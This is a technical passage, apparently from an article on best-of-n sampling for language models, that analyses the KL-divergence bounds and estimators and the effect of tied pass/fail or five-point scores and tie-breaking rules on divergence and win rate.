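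Majority voting can stay far below the limit. For the question about 91, the base policy wrongly answers "Yes" 80% of the time, and a majority vote among three draws raises that to 89.6%. The vote makes the wrong answer more likely, with a KL divergence of 0.034 nats from the base policy. Best-of-3 reaches 0.207 nats, and the limit for n = 3 is 0.432 nats.

The limit also improves on a published bound for *soft best-of-n*, which returns one of the n draws at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score). At β = 0 every draw has the same chance, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For scores between 0 and 1, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that the KL divergence is at most

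log( n / (1 + (n−1)·e^(−β)) ).

This bound is exact at β = 0, where both it and the KL divergence are zero. For large β it approaches log n, which Aminian and colleagues acknowledge is looser than the known bound for best-of-n. Since soft best-of-n returns one of its n draws, log n − (n−1)/n is a valid bound at every β. It is the smaller of the two bounds when β is above about 1 for n = 4, or about 3.6 for n = 64.

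Sriraman and Block analyze a broader setting, in which an algorithm draws N responses, scores them with a reward model and then produces an answer. The same limit applies to any such algorithm that returns one of its N draws, however elaborately it uses the scores.

Sometimes the cruder bound log n is enough. It follows from the set inequality for a single response. Since 1 − (1 − p)^n is never more than n·p, no selection rule can make a response more than n times as likely. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) uses this bound to compare best-of-n with the policy that has the highest average reward within a KL budget of δ nats per token, for an output of m tokens. Setting n = exp(mδ) keeps best-of-n within the same budget. The formula's correction, (n − 1)/n, is less than one nat in total, so it makes almost no difference per token when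 the output is long.

The limit holds only if the number of draws is fixed in advance. The policy that keeps only the top 1/n of responses has a KL divergence of log n, which is above the limit, so no way of choosing among n draws can reproduce it exactly. The limit also doesn't apply to a system that reads n drafts and writes a new answer from them. The new answer may be one that the base policy would almost never produce, and the set inequality fails if the output can differ from every draw.

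## Many equally likely answers and one rare best answer: the size of the error and better estimates

With two equally likely answers, the KL formula is almost 50% too high at n = 2. Language models usually have far more than two possible answers, and those answers are rarely equally likely. Having many answers makes the formula more accurate, but having a few common ones can make it much less accurate. The two examples below show each effect separately.

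### A thousand equally likely answers

Suppose a model names a whole number from 1 to 1,000, each with equal probability, and larger numbers score higher. With L equally likely answers, the largest possible KL divergence is log L, which is 6.908 nats for L = 1,000. Best-of-n approaches this limit as n grows, because the top answer becomes almost certain to appear among the draws.

| n | KL formula (nats) | True KL divergence (nats) | Gap (nats) |
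|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.403 | 1.403 | 0.000004 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 3.615 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 5.868 | 0.041 |
| 10,000 | 8.210 | 6.907 | 1.303 |
| 100,000 | 10.513 | 6.908 | 3.605 |

The formula is almost exact up to a few hundred draws and still within 1% at n = 1,000. Soon after, the true divergence levels off, and from about 2,700 draws the formula exceeds log L. Beirami and colleagues plot the same comparison for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 answers, and in each plot the true curve flattens when n is about equal to L.

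We can see why by using the intervals from the two-answer case. Each answer now has an interval of length 1/L, and the highest of the n random points has density n·v^(n−1) at v. Let s = n/L, and let x be the number of interval lengths between v and the top of the line, so that v = 1 − x/L. For large n and L, v^(n−1) is close to e^(−sx).

An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere. Within each interval near the top, the density therefore rises by the same factor, e^s, and each interval loses the same divergence when its points merge into one answer. The gap is the average of these losses, so it equals the loss in any one of them. If z runs from 0 to 1 across an interval, the density inside it is s·e^(sz)/(e^s − 1). The log of this density is s·z − log((e^s − 1)/s), and the average of z is 1/(1 − e^(−s)) − 1/s. Averaging the log therefore gives

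gap ≈ s/(1 − e^(−s)) − 1 − log( (e^s − 1)/s ).

This is 0.0004 at s = 0.1, 0.041 at s = 1 and 1.30 at s = 10, which matches the table. It is about s²/24 for small s and about log s − 1 for large s.

The gap depends only on the ratio n/L, which is n times the probability of a single answer. A thousand equally likely answers give a gap of 0.0004 nats at n = 100, and a million would give the same gap at n = 100,000.

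Repeated draws become common long before n is large enough for the formula to fail. A hundred draws from a thousand answers contain about five matching pairs on average. Most of these pairs score below the best draw, and the winning answer is drawn more than once in only 5% of runs.

### Bounds on the gap

Beirami and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap that holds for any base policy with distinct scores:

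gap ≤ 2n(n−1) × sum over y of p(y)².

The sum of squared probabilities is the chance that two independent draws give the same response. Since n draws contain n(n−1)/2 pairs, the bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs. If no response has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ.

This bound is good enough for most long texts. If every response has a probability below one in a trillion, the bound at n = 1,000 is below 0.000002 nats. For the thousand equally likely answers, it is useful only at small n. At n = 100 it gives 19.8 nats, although the true gap is 0.0004 and the KL formula itself gives 3.6. From n = 37 onward the bound is larger than the KL formula, so it no longer rules out a true divergence of zero.

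The bound loses accuracy at several steps of its proof. The proof first replaces the average of a log ratio over each interval with the largest value, about 0.05, and then replaces that with a simpler expression about twice as large. Together these steps raise the total from 0.0004 to about 0.1. The proof then treats every response as if it were near the top of the ranking, which raises the total to 9.9, even though best-of-100 hardly ever returns a response from the bottom half. The last factor of 2 is included so that one expression covers both narrow and wide intervals.

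A much sharper bound comes from calculating the loss inside an interval in a different way. Take an interval from a to b, and let ℓ = log(b/a). The divergence between the highest point within the interval and a uniform point within it is

(n−1)² × integral from 0 to 1 of t·V(t) dt,

where V(t) is the variance of log v when v has a density proportional to v^(t(n−1)) on the interval. As t goes from 0 to 1, this density changes from the uniform one to that of the highest point, and the integral adds up the divergence along the way. The variance has a closed form,

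V(t) = 1/r² − ( ℓ / (2·sinh(rℓ/2)) )², with r = t(n−1) + 1,

where sinh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/2. It increases with ℓ but never exceeds ℓ²/12, the variance of a uniform point on an interval of length ℓ. The integral of t from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so the loss inside the interval is at most (n−1)²ℓ²/24. Averaging over the responses that best-of-n returns gives

gap ≤ (n−1)²/24 × average of ( log(F/F⁻) )²,

where F⁻ and F are the lower and upper ends of the response's interval. (The lowest-scoring response has F⁻ = 0 and needs its exact loss, p^n times the KL formula, which is negligible here.)

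Near the top of the ranking, log(F/F⁻) is close to p, so the bound is roughly (n·p)²/24. For the thousand answers, this gives 0.0004 nats at n = 100 and 0.042 nats at n = 1,000, both very close to the true values. At n = 10,000 it gives 4.2 nats, about three times the true value.

Beirami and colleagues write in their conclusion that the gap is small if n times the base probability of the returned response is much less than 1. Their upper bound requires a stricter condition, that n² times the largest probability is small. The sharper bound supports the condition in their conclusion.

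To bound the gap from below, Beirami and colleagues keep only the loss from the best possible response. Every other response adds something positive, so the gap can't be smaller. If the best response has probability ε, then

gap ≥ (1−(1−ε)^n) × ( log( nε/(1−(1−ε)^n) ) − (n−1)/n ) − (n−1)(1−ε)^n × log(1−ε).

For large n this grows like log(nε), so the gap exceeds any given number of nats once n is large enough, provided the best response has positive probability. The required n depends on ε. Ten draws may be enough for a two-word answer, but nobody will ever draw enough for an essay with a probability of 10^(−50).

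Here are both published bounds for the thousand equally likely answers:

| n | Lower bound (nats) | True gap (nats) | Upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 | 19.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.041 | 1,998 |
| 10,000 | 1.303 | 1.303 | 199,980 |

The lower bound becomes accurate once best-of-n nearly always returns the top answer, since almost all of the gap then comes from that answer's interval.

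Balasundaram and Rameshwar use the same model of equally likely answers to study how far best-of-n is from the policy with the highest average reward for a limited KL divergence. They choose a reward for which the two policies are identical when scores never tie. With L answers, the KL divergence between the two policies is about n/(8(n−2)L²), or 0.0000001 nats for n = 100 and L = 1,000. The KL formula's error in the same case is about 3,000 times larger. Grouping points into answers changes both policies in almost the same way, so they stay close even as the formula becomes less accurate.

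### One rare best answer

The second example, also from Beirami and colleagues, has only five answers. The best has a probability of 0.0001, and the other four are equally likely, at just under 0.25 each. This could represent a hard question with four common wrong answers, some worse than others, and a correct answer that the model produces once in 10,000 attempts.

| n | Chance of returning the best answer | True KL divergence (nats) | KL formula (nats) | Gap (nats) |
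|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.16 | 1.40 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.41 | 3.62 | 2.21 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.82 | 5.91 | 4.09 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 5.67 | 8.21 | 2.54 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.21 | 10.51 | 1.30 |

At n = 10 the formula is still fairly close to the true divergence. By n = 100, best-of-n returns the second-best answer 99% of the time, about four times its original probability, so the true divergence is about log 4, or 1.39 nats. It then barely changes until n is large enough to find the best answer, while the formula keeps rising.

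The plateau ends when n approaches 10,000, the average number of draws it takes to find the best answer. Returning that answer every time would make it 10,000 times as likely as before, which corresponds to a divergence of log 10,000 ≈ 9.21 nats. The true divergence rises toward this value and levels off.

If the base policy has several rare, high-ranking answers, the divergence can rise in steps as n grows. Beirami and colleagues also plot a case with 200 answers, in which the best, second-best and third-best have probabilities of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1. While best-of-n mostly returns an answer of probability p, the divergence is near log(1/p), so the three steps are at about 2.3, 6.9 and 11.5 nats. The divergence rises to the second step at around n = 1,000 and to the third at around n = 100,000.

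The gap in the five-answer example peaks at 4.3 nats near n = 2,000, shrinks to about 0.6 near n = 40,000, and then grows again without limit. It shrinks because best-of-n switches from an answer with a wide interval to one with a very narrow interval, where little divergence is lost. It grows again because, with still more draws, even the narrow interval is wide compared with the distance between the highest point and the top of the line.

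Neither published bound is close to the true gap on the first plateau. At n = 100, the upper bound is 4,949 nats and the lower bound is 0.00000004, while the true gap is 2.21. The lower bound counts only the best answer, which best-of-100 rarely returns. Nearly all of the gap comes from the second-best answer, whose interval runs from 0.75 to 0.9999. The gap therefore depends mainly on the probability of the answer that best-of-n returns at the given n, which may be thousands of times larger than the probability of the best possible answer.

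### Estimating the divergence from the returned response

Anyone who runs best-of-n can usually calculate the probability that the base model gives to the returned response. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response. Beirami and colleagues use this probability, ε, to estimate the KL divergence.

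An exact calculation would also require the rank. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response with rank F by (F^n − (F−ε)^n)/ε, and the KL divergence is the average log of this factor. But the rank of a returned response is usually close to 1 and therefore hard to measure. In the five-answer example, the second-best answer has rank 0.9999, and distinguishing this from 1 would take thousands of extra draws.

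The simplest solution is to assume that F = 1. Since x^n curves upward, the difference F^n − (F−ε)^n is largest at F = 1, so the assumption can only make the factor too large. This gives the first estimator,

log( (1 − (1−ε)^n) / ε ).

This estimator's average over returned responses is never below the true KL divergence. When ε is much larger than 1/n, the average is close to log(1/ε), the height of the plateau for that response. The estimator performs worst when ε is much smaller than 1/n. The KL formula is nearly exact there, but the average approaches log n, which exceeds the formula by (n−1)/n, or almost one nat. Beirami and colleagues therefore call this estimator loose.

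The estimator they propose corrects this by including the possibility that best-of-n returns something else. Imagine a base policy whose best response has probability ε and whose other responses never tie. On the line from 0 to 1, the best response occupies the interval from 1−ε to 1, and everything below is continuous. The exact KL divergence of best-of-n for this imaginary policy is

d_n(ε) = (1−ε)^n × ( log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ) + (1 − (1−ε)^n) × log( (1 − (1−ε)^n) / ε ).

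The first part is the integral of n·v^(n−1) × log(n·v^(n−1)) from v = 0 to 1−ε, which covers the runs in which all n points fall below 1−ε. The second part is the best response's ordinary contribution to the KL divergence, which covers the runs in which best-of-n returns that response.

If ε is the probability of the real policy's best response, then d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the true divergence, because the lower-scoring responses also have intervals of positive length, and merging the points within each interval can only reduce the divergence. In practice the best response's probability is often unknown, since n draws may not include that response, so the estimator uses the probability of the returned response instead.

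For equally likely answers, ε is always 1/L, so each estimator gives the same value on every run. With a thousand answers and n = 1,000, the true divergence is 5.868 nats. The proposed estimator gives 5.883, the KL formula gives 5.909, and the loose estimator gives 6.449.

In the five-answer example with n = 100, best-of-n returns the second-best answer in 99% of runs. For this answer ε is 0.25 and (1−ε)^100 is practically zero, so the estimator reduces to log(1/0.25), or 1.39 nats. In the other 1% of runs, best-of-n returns the best answer, with ε = 0.0001, and the estimator gives 3.62 nats, the same as the KL formula to two decimals. The average is 0.99 × 1.39 + 0.01 × 3.62 = 1.41 nats, which is also the true divergence.

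| n | Estimate if the best answer is found | Estimate otherwise | Average estimate | True KL divergence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.39 | 1.409 | 1.408 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.39 | 1.817 | 1.817 | 1.33 |
| 10,000 | 8.18 | 1.39 | 5.684 | 5.674 | 3.28 |

The average is accurate to within 0.01 nats in all three rows, but single estimates are much less reliable. At n = 10,000, every run gives either 1.39 or 8.18 nats, and both are at least 2.5 nats from the true value.

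Beirami and colleagues also tried the proposed estimator on responses from the language model Gemma. The estimator assumes that different responses have different scores, and it can be far too high when many responses share a score, as with pass/fail grading.

### How many runs the estimate needs

Beirami and colleagues prove that d_n(ε) lies between zero and the KL formula, whichever response is returned. It cannot exceed the formula because it equals the formula minus the loss that a top-ranked response of probability ε would cause, and this loss is never negative. A single estimate can still be far below the true divergence.

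The same range keeps the standard deviation of an estimate below log n. The standard deviation of an average of M independent estimates falls as 1/√M, so about (log n/δ)² estimates are needed to bring it below δ. Beirami and colleagues conclude from the same limit that about log n × log(1/δ) estimates are enough, which doesn't follow.

The difference is large in the five-answer example. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1 nats, log n × log(1/δ) is about 21. The average of 21 estimates has a standard deviation of 0.7 nats, seven times the target. Reducing it to 0.1 nats takes almost 1,100 estimates of 10,000 draws each, or about 11 million draws in total.

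Reusing draws reduces the number needed. Beirami and colleagues suggest resampling them, and the *WebGPT* method of averaging over every group of n in one large pool would also work. But neither method can reveal an answer that the pool doesn't contain. A pool of 1,000 draws from the five-answer policy has a 90% chance of missing the best answer. When it does, every group within it gives at most 1.39 nats, and the data give no sign that the true divergence at n = 1,000 is 1.82 nats.

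One run per prompt may be enough to estimate an average over many prompts, because errors on different prompts tend to cancel out. The number of runs matters a great deal for a claim about a single prompt with a rare good answer.

### Why the average estimate is an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average of the proposed estimator is never below the true KL divergence. They report that tens of thousands of randomly generated examples agree with this. They give no proof, but one follows from the losses inside the intervals.

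Let D(x) be the divergence lost inside an interval whose length is a fraction x of its upper end. Only this fraction matters, since stretching the interval doesn't change the divergence. A response with base probability p and rank F has an interval from F−p to F. If best-of-n returns it with probability q, it adds

q × D(p/F)

to the gap between the KL formula and the true divergence. When best-of-n returns this response, the estimator instead subtracts from the KL formula the loss of a top-ranked response with the same probability, which is (1−(1−p)^n) × D(p). In the average estimate, the response therefore accounts for a subtraction of

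q × (1−(1−p)^n) × D(p).

This is never more than the true loss. The rank F is at most 1, so p/F is at least p. The loss D increases with the fraction, because a larger fraction means a larger ℓ in the variance formula above, and the variance V(t) increases with ℓ. So D(p/F) is at least D(p), and the factor 1−(1−p)^n is at most 1. The estimator therefore never subtracts too much for any response, so its average cannot be below the true KL divergence.

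The proof doesn't need the factor 1−(1−p)^n, so leaving it out gives a better estimator whose average is still an upper bound:

log( (1−(1−ε)^n) / ε ) + (n−1) × (1−ε)^n × log(1−ε) / (1−(1−ε)^n).

The first term is the loose estimator, and the second is a negative correction that approaches −(n−1)/n for very rare responses. Like d_n(ε), their sum always lies between zero and the KL formula. For a thousand equally likely answers and n = 1,000, it gives 5.868 nats, matching the true value to three decimals, while d_n(ε) gives 5.883. In the five-answer example at n = 10,000, it reduces the error of the average from 0.01 nats to less than 0.0001. The scatter between runs stays about the same, so this estimator needs just as many runs.

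### An estimate from the scores alone

These estimators all require the base probability of the returned response. In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) study an estimator that uses only the scores and apply it to soft best-of-n, in which higher-scoring draws get larger selection weights. The estimate for one set of draws is log n minus the entropy of the n selection weights, where entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread. The estimate is zero when the weights are equal and log n when one draw has all the weight.

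Phan and colleagues prove that the average of this estimate is at least the true KL divergence of soft best-of-n. As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches a fixed policy that favors high scores, and they also prove that the average estimate exceeds that policy's KL divergence by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. Their numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is closer to 0.15 nats.

Ordinary best-of-n is the limiting case in which all the weight goes to the highest-scoring draws. If k draws share the top score, each gets a weight of 1/k, and the estimate becomes log n − log k. In the five-answer example with n = 100, the second-best answer usually comes up about 25 times, which gives log(100/25) = 1.39 nats. The estimate averages 1.43 nats over all runs, close to the true 1.41, and it doesn't require knowing the base probability of any answer.

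The method works less well when the top draw is usually unique, because log n − log k is then just log n. For a thousand equally likely answers and n = 1,000, the estimate averages 6.56 nats, compared with 5.91 from the KL formula. The KL formula is also an upper bound, so it is always safe to use the smaller of the two numbers.

Phan and colleagues tested how many sets of draws to average, using bell-shaped distributions over 1,000 points. In their tests, 16 sets were enough for a reliable upper bound, and with 64 the average was very close to its true value. More sets are needed when the best answer is rare. For ordinary best-of-n in the five-answer example with n = 10,000, the average of 16 estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.9 nats.

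They also provide a lower bound, so that two estimates can bracket the true divergence. For each returned response, the method draws many new sets of n−1 competitors and calculates the response's chance of selection against each set. The average chance, multiplied by n, estimates how many times more likely selection has made the response. The log of this estimate is too low on average, because the log curve bends downward, but it approaches the correct value as the number of new sets grows.

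This works well for soft best-of-n, where every draw has some chance of selection. With ordinary best-of-n, a response can lose to every new set. Its estimated factor is then zero, and the log of zero is minus infinity. Phan and colleagues replace negative results with zero, so one such response reduces the lower bound to zero, a bound that holds for any KL divergence.

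## A pass/fail reward: divergence when scores tie

A language model can write a huge number of different programs to sort dates, each so improbable that a thousand draws will hardly ever repeat one. If every program had a different score, the KL formula would be almost exact. But programmers usually grade code with unit tests, which run a program and compare its output with the right answer. If the grader records only whether a program passes all the tests, a few draws are enough to produce a tie. Ties alone can make the formula too high by several nats.

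Let p be the probability that a base response passes. Best-of-n returns a failing program only if all n draws fail, so it returns a passing one with probability

q = 1 − (1−p)^n.

Suppose the sampler picks at random among the draws that tie for the highest score. It then has no way to favor one passing program over another, so selection multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, q/p. It multiplies the probability of every failing program by (1−q)/(1−p), which equals (1−p)^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average log of these factors over the returned programs:

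KL divergence = q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·log((1−q)/(1−p)).

The second term is never positive, because selection never makes failing programs more common. The first term is at most log(1/p), because q is at most 1. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds log(1/p), no matter how many programs the sampler draws.

For p = 0.3 the ceiling is log(1/0.3), or 1.204 nats:

| n | Pass rate of best-of-n | True KL divergence (nats) | KL formula (nats) |
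|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 76% | 0.449 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 94% | 0.935 | 1.204 |
| 16 | 99.7% | 1.179 | 1.835 |
| 64 | almost 100% | 1.204 | 3.175 |

The formula's value reaches the ceiling at n = 8 and keeps growing. With p = 0.5, the true divergences are the same as for two equally likely answers, even though there may be trillions of different programs that pass and trillions that fail.

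The error also depends on how hard the problem is. Here are four problems at n = 64, where the formula always gives 3.175 nats:

| Base pass rate | Pass rate of best-of-64 | True KL divergence (nats) | Ceiling log(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost 100% | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 30% | almost 100% | 1.204 | 1.204 |
| 5% | 96% | 2.725 | 2.996 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.197 | 6.908 |

On the easiest problem, most base responses already pass, so selection changes little. On the hardest problem, 64 draws usually contain no passing program, and the sampler returns a random failure, which is close to an ordinary base response. The divergence is largest in between, at a pass rate of about 4.5%, where it is still only 2.73 nats.

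### Two versions of the probability formula, two different errors

A model with only three programs shows what happens under ties to the expression F^n − (F⁻)^n, where F is the rank of a response and F⁻ the share of base responses that score strictly lower. Programs A and B pass the tests and have base probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. Program C fails and has a base probability of 0.7. For n = 2:

| Program | F^n − (F⁻)^n | True probability with random ties |
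|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Sum | 1.51 | 1 |

Both A and B have F = 1 and F⁻ = 0.7, so the expression gives each of them 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, which is the probability that best-of-2 returns *some* passing program. It assigns the probability of the whole tied group to each member, so it counts that probability once for every passing program.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to imitate best-of-n and writes the same probability in a different form, as (F⁻ + p(y))^n − (F⁻)^n. The two forms agree when every response has its own score, which the paper assumes at this point. When responses tie, the first form gives them too much probability and the second too little. For the three programs, the second form gives 0.32, 0.15 and 0.49, which add up to 0.96. The missing 0.04 is the probability of drawing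 A and B together, which the second form leaves out because it counts only the runs in which every draw other than y scores strictly lower.

For long programs the shortfall is much larger. If p = 0.3 and n = 4, the second form counts a passing program almost only when the other three draws fail. The probabilities of all passing programs then add up to 0.41, but the true total is 0.76. A failing program with a base probability of 10^(−50) gets 10^(−200), but its true probability is about 3 × 10^(−51). A model trained to match these numbers on a pass/fail reward would learn to give failing programs far lower probabilities than best-of-n does.

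### The corrected probability

We can draw from the base policy in two steps, first drawing a score and then drawing a response from the base policy's responses with that score. This gives the same distribution as drawing a response directly. When ties are broken at random, the sampler's choice among the n draws depends only on their scores. Given its score, the selected response therefore has the same distribution as a base policy response with that score.

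The mass of the tied group therefore has to be shared out in proportion to base probability. The group's base probability is F − F⁻, so

q(y) = (F^n − (F⁻)^n) × p(y) / (F − F⁻).

Program A gets 0.51 × 0.2/0.3 = 0.34, as in the table. If no other response has the same score, F − F⁻ equals p(y) and the expression reduces to the familiar one.

*BOND* derives a sum for the best-of-n probability that equals this corrected formula, whether or not scores tie. For program A it gives 0.2 × (1 + 0.7) = 0.34. The paper assumes a strict order on all responses, and a footnote suggests breaking ties by any arbitrary strict order. But if two responses can share a score, the proof adds up exactly the cases in which y is the first maximum found. The formula is therefore right for a sampler that breaks ties at random if F and F⁻ are defined by scores alone, and for one that breaks ties by a strict order if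 they are defined by positions in that order.

*BOND* writes the sum as F^(n−1) times a correction factor, 1 + F⁻/F + … + (F⁻/F)^(n−1), which matters much more with a pass/fail reward than with a fine-grained one. When draws never tie, the factor equals n for every response and cancels out. *BOND* drops it from the reward in one of its two training objectives because the factor made little difference in the experiments, which used learned reward models. If programs pass their unit tests with probability p = 0.3 and n = 4, the factor is 2.53 for a passing program and 1 for a failing one. Without it, the target policy would pass 56% of the time instead of 76%.

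### The bound survives

When ties are broken at random, the factor q(y)/p(y) is the same for all responses with the same score. The KL divergence between the two distributions over responses therefore equals the KL divergence between the two distributions over scores. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove this equality for a different policy, which multiplies each base probability by exp(β × score) and rescales. Their proof requires only that the factor be a function of the score, so it also covers best-of-n with random tie-breaking.

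For a grader with any number of possible scores, this gives

KL divergence = sum over scores of (F^n − (F⁻)^n) × log( (F^n − (F⁻)^n) / (F − F⁻) ).

Each score now occupies one interval on the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to the share of base responses that receive it. The inequality that Beirami and colleagues prove for a single interval holds whether the interval represents one response or many. Adding up the intervals therefore gives log n − (n−1)/n again as an upper bound on the KL divergence.

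The proof in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* also applies, because random tie-breaking provides the one rule it needs. The proof has to turn a score back into a response, and with random tie-breaking it can do this by drawing from the base policy's responses with that score.

The published upper bound on the gap, 2n(n−1) times the sum of squared response probabilities, does not hold for a pass/fail reward. For long programs at n = 1,000, the bound is practically zero, but the actual gap is 4.7 nats if the pass rate is 0.3. The bound is valid if it uses the sum of squared score probabilities instead, which is the chance that two draws tie. Here that chance is 0.58, so the corrected bound is over a million nats, which is too large to be useful.

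Partial credit brings the divergence much closer to the formula only if it distinguishes among the top-scoring responses. Suppose the grader splits the failing 70% into programs that pass no tests (40%) and programs that pass some (30%). At n = 8 the KL divergence rises only from 0.93 to 0.98 nats, and it cannot exceed 1.204 nats however large n is, because 30% of base responses still share the highest score. A grader that ranked the passing programs by running time would remove that ceiling.

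### Tie-breaking rules

Many implementations do not choose at random among tied draws. Python's built-in max function, for example, returns the first maximum it finds. This gives the same distribution as a random choice because the draws are independent and come from the same policy. They are therefore *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them does not change any probabilities. A particular passing program is equally likely to be returned whether the rule picks the first passing draw, the last, or one at random.

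Breaking ties in favor of the first passing sample also saves computation, because the sampler can stop as soon as it finds one. With p = 0.3 and a limit of 64 draws, it takes 3.3 draws on average, and its output has exactly the same distribution as best-of-64.

The equivalence depends on the list order being independent of the responses' content. A server that generates 64 programs in parallel may list them in the order they finish. Short programs tend to finish first, so picking the first maximum found then comes close to picking the shortest passing program.

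A tie-breaking rule that depends on the responses themselves can change the divergence a great deal. Amini and colleagues propose such a rule, which ranks responses by reward and breaks ties by a fixed order, such as alphabetical order. This makes their probability formula correct again, since no two different responses now tie. But the fixed order acts as a second, finer score, which best-of-n optimizes along with the reward.

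With the three programs, if the later letter wins a tie, best-of-2 returns B with probability 0.19 instead of 0.17 and A with probability 0.32 instead of 0.34. The effect is much larger with long programs. At p = 0.3 and n = 64, about 19 draws pass, and the sampler returns the one that comes last alphabetically. The user sees more programs that begin with "while" and fewer that begin with "def". Since each program is very rare, the divergence is almost equal to the formula's 3.17 nats, up from 1.20 with random tie-breaking, while the pass rate stays the same.

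We can separate the two effects with the chain rule for KL divergence, which splits the total into

- the KL divergence between the two distributions over scores, and
- the average, over returned scores, of the KL divergence between the best-of-n responses with that score and the base responses with that score.

Tie-breaking cannot affect the winning score, so the divergence between the score distributions is the same for every rule. The average divergence within scores is zero for random tie-breaking and can't be negative for any other rule, so random tie-breaking gives the smallest divergence best-of-n can have for a given grader. The largest possible value is log n − (n−1)/n, which bounds the divergence of every rule that picks one of n draws. For p = 0.3 and n = 64, the tie-breaking rule alone can move the divergence anywhere between 1.20 and 3.17 nats.

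The extra divergence from breaking ties is useful if the order favors something the user wants. For someone who wants short programs, choosing the shortest passing program adds divergence that reflects an intended change. The total stays somewhat below the formula's value because programs of equal length still tie. Breaking ties alphabetically adds divergence without serving any such preference.

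A tie-breaking order can increase the KL divergence without noticeably changing the output. Suppose the sampler breaks ties by a hash, a random-looking number computed from the text by a fixed procedure. The returned programs would be as long, as fast and as readable as with random tie-breaking. Nobody could tell the two samplers apart without knowing the hash, yet the KL divergence would again be close to 3.17 nats. This is a reason to be cautious when interpreting a divergence measured over exact texts.

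### Why the response's probability does not help

The estimator d_n(ε), which uses the base probability ε of the returned response to calculate the divergence, cannot account for ties between different responses. For a long program, ε is practically zero, so d_n(ε) equals the KL formula. At p = 0.3 and n = 64, it gives 3.17 nats in every run, while the true value is 1.20. It is still a valid upper bound, but no better than the formula. Because the estimate doesn't vary between runs, it could also be mistaken for a precise one.

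Such ties can occur even in some of Beirami and colleagues' experiments with Gemma. They used prompts such as "Give three tips for staying healthy" and scored each response by its negative length, so shorter responses won and different responses of the same length tied. The effect is probably small when lengths vary widely. With 100 equally likely lengths and n = 20, breaking ties at random would reduce the divergence by less than 0.002 nats. The reduction could be larger for prompts whose answers come in only a few lengths.

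### Estimating the pass rate instead

The direct remedy is to estimate p. Running best-of-n already involves scoring n base responses, and the share that pass can be used as the estimate of p in the expression for the KL divergence. This doesn't require response probabilities, so it also works for models whose probabilities are unavailable. For a grader with more than two scores, the share of draws at each score gives estimates of F and F⁻ for the general sum. The scores-only estimate of Phan and colleagues, log n − log k when k draws tie for the top, works for the same reason. With 19 passes out of 64, it gives 1.21 nats.

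Once n is large enough for best-of-n to pass nearly every time, the divergence is close to log(1/p), and an estimate of p from N draws gives it a standard error of about

√( (1−p) / (pN) ).

At p = 0.3, this is 0.19 nats for 64 draws and 0.05 nats for 1,000. Even the 64-draw estimate is much more accurate than the formula, which is off by 1.97 nats.

The divergence is harder to estimate when passes are rare. If none of 64 draws passes, the estimate is zero, but the pass rate could still be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence. The divergence of best-of-64 could then be anywhere from zero to 2.73 nats. If none of 1,000 draws passes, the upper limits fall to 0.3% for the pass rate and 0.56 nats for the divergence.

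Amini and colleagues tested how many samples it takes to estimate the distribution of scores for prompts that ask a model to continue a movie review. They compared estimates from smaller samples with an estimate from 600, using a standard statistical test for a difference between two distributions. The test found a difference for 1.14% of 5,000 prompts with 100 samples, and for none with 250. These results are only partly encouraging, because the test found a difference for just 6% of prompts even with 5 samples, which reflects its weakness on small samples more than the quality of the estimates. Best-of-n also depends mostly on the top of the distribution, where a sample contains the fewest responses.

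Estimating the mass of each score works best when the scores are coarse. If all N draws have different scores, the method treats them as N equally likely answers, so the estimate cannot exceed log N even though the true divergence may. For scores that never tie, the estimate is about 0.04 nats too low when N = n and 1.3 nats too low when n is ten times N. N should therefore be several times n unless the top score is common. Unlike the KL formula, this estimate is not an upper bound on the divergence.

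For a benchmark with many prompts, the divergence has to be computed from each prompt's own pass rate and then averaged. Suppose half the problems have a pass rate of 90% and the other half 0.1%. At n = 64 their divergences are 0.105 and 0.197 nats, so the average is 0.15. Using the overall pass rate of 45% instead would give 0.80 nats, more than five times the correct average.

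## A five-point judge: win rate when scores tie

Many language-model judges score each response from 1 to 5. Suppose the base policy's responses to some prompt receive each score equally often. Best-of-16 returns a 5 unless all 16 draws score lower, which has probability 0.8^16, or 2.8%. A 5 beats a fresh base response 80% of the time and ties with it 20% of the time, so if a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. A 4 has a win rate of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Averaged over the scores that best-of-16 returns, the win rate is 0.894, while the formula n/(n+1) gives 0.941.

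| n | True win rate | Win-rate formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.660 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.787 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| 16 | 0.894 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 0.900 | 0.985 |

The true win rate cannot exceed 0.9, because even a policy that always returned a 5 would tie with a fifth of base responses. The formula n/(n+1) exceeds 0.9 from n = 10 onward.

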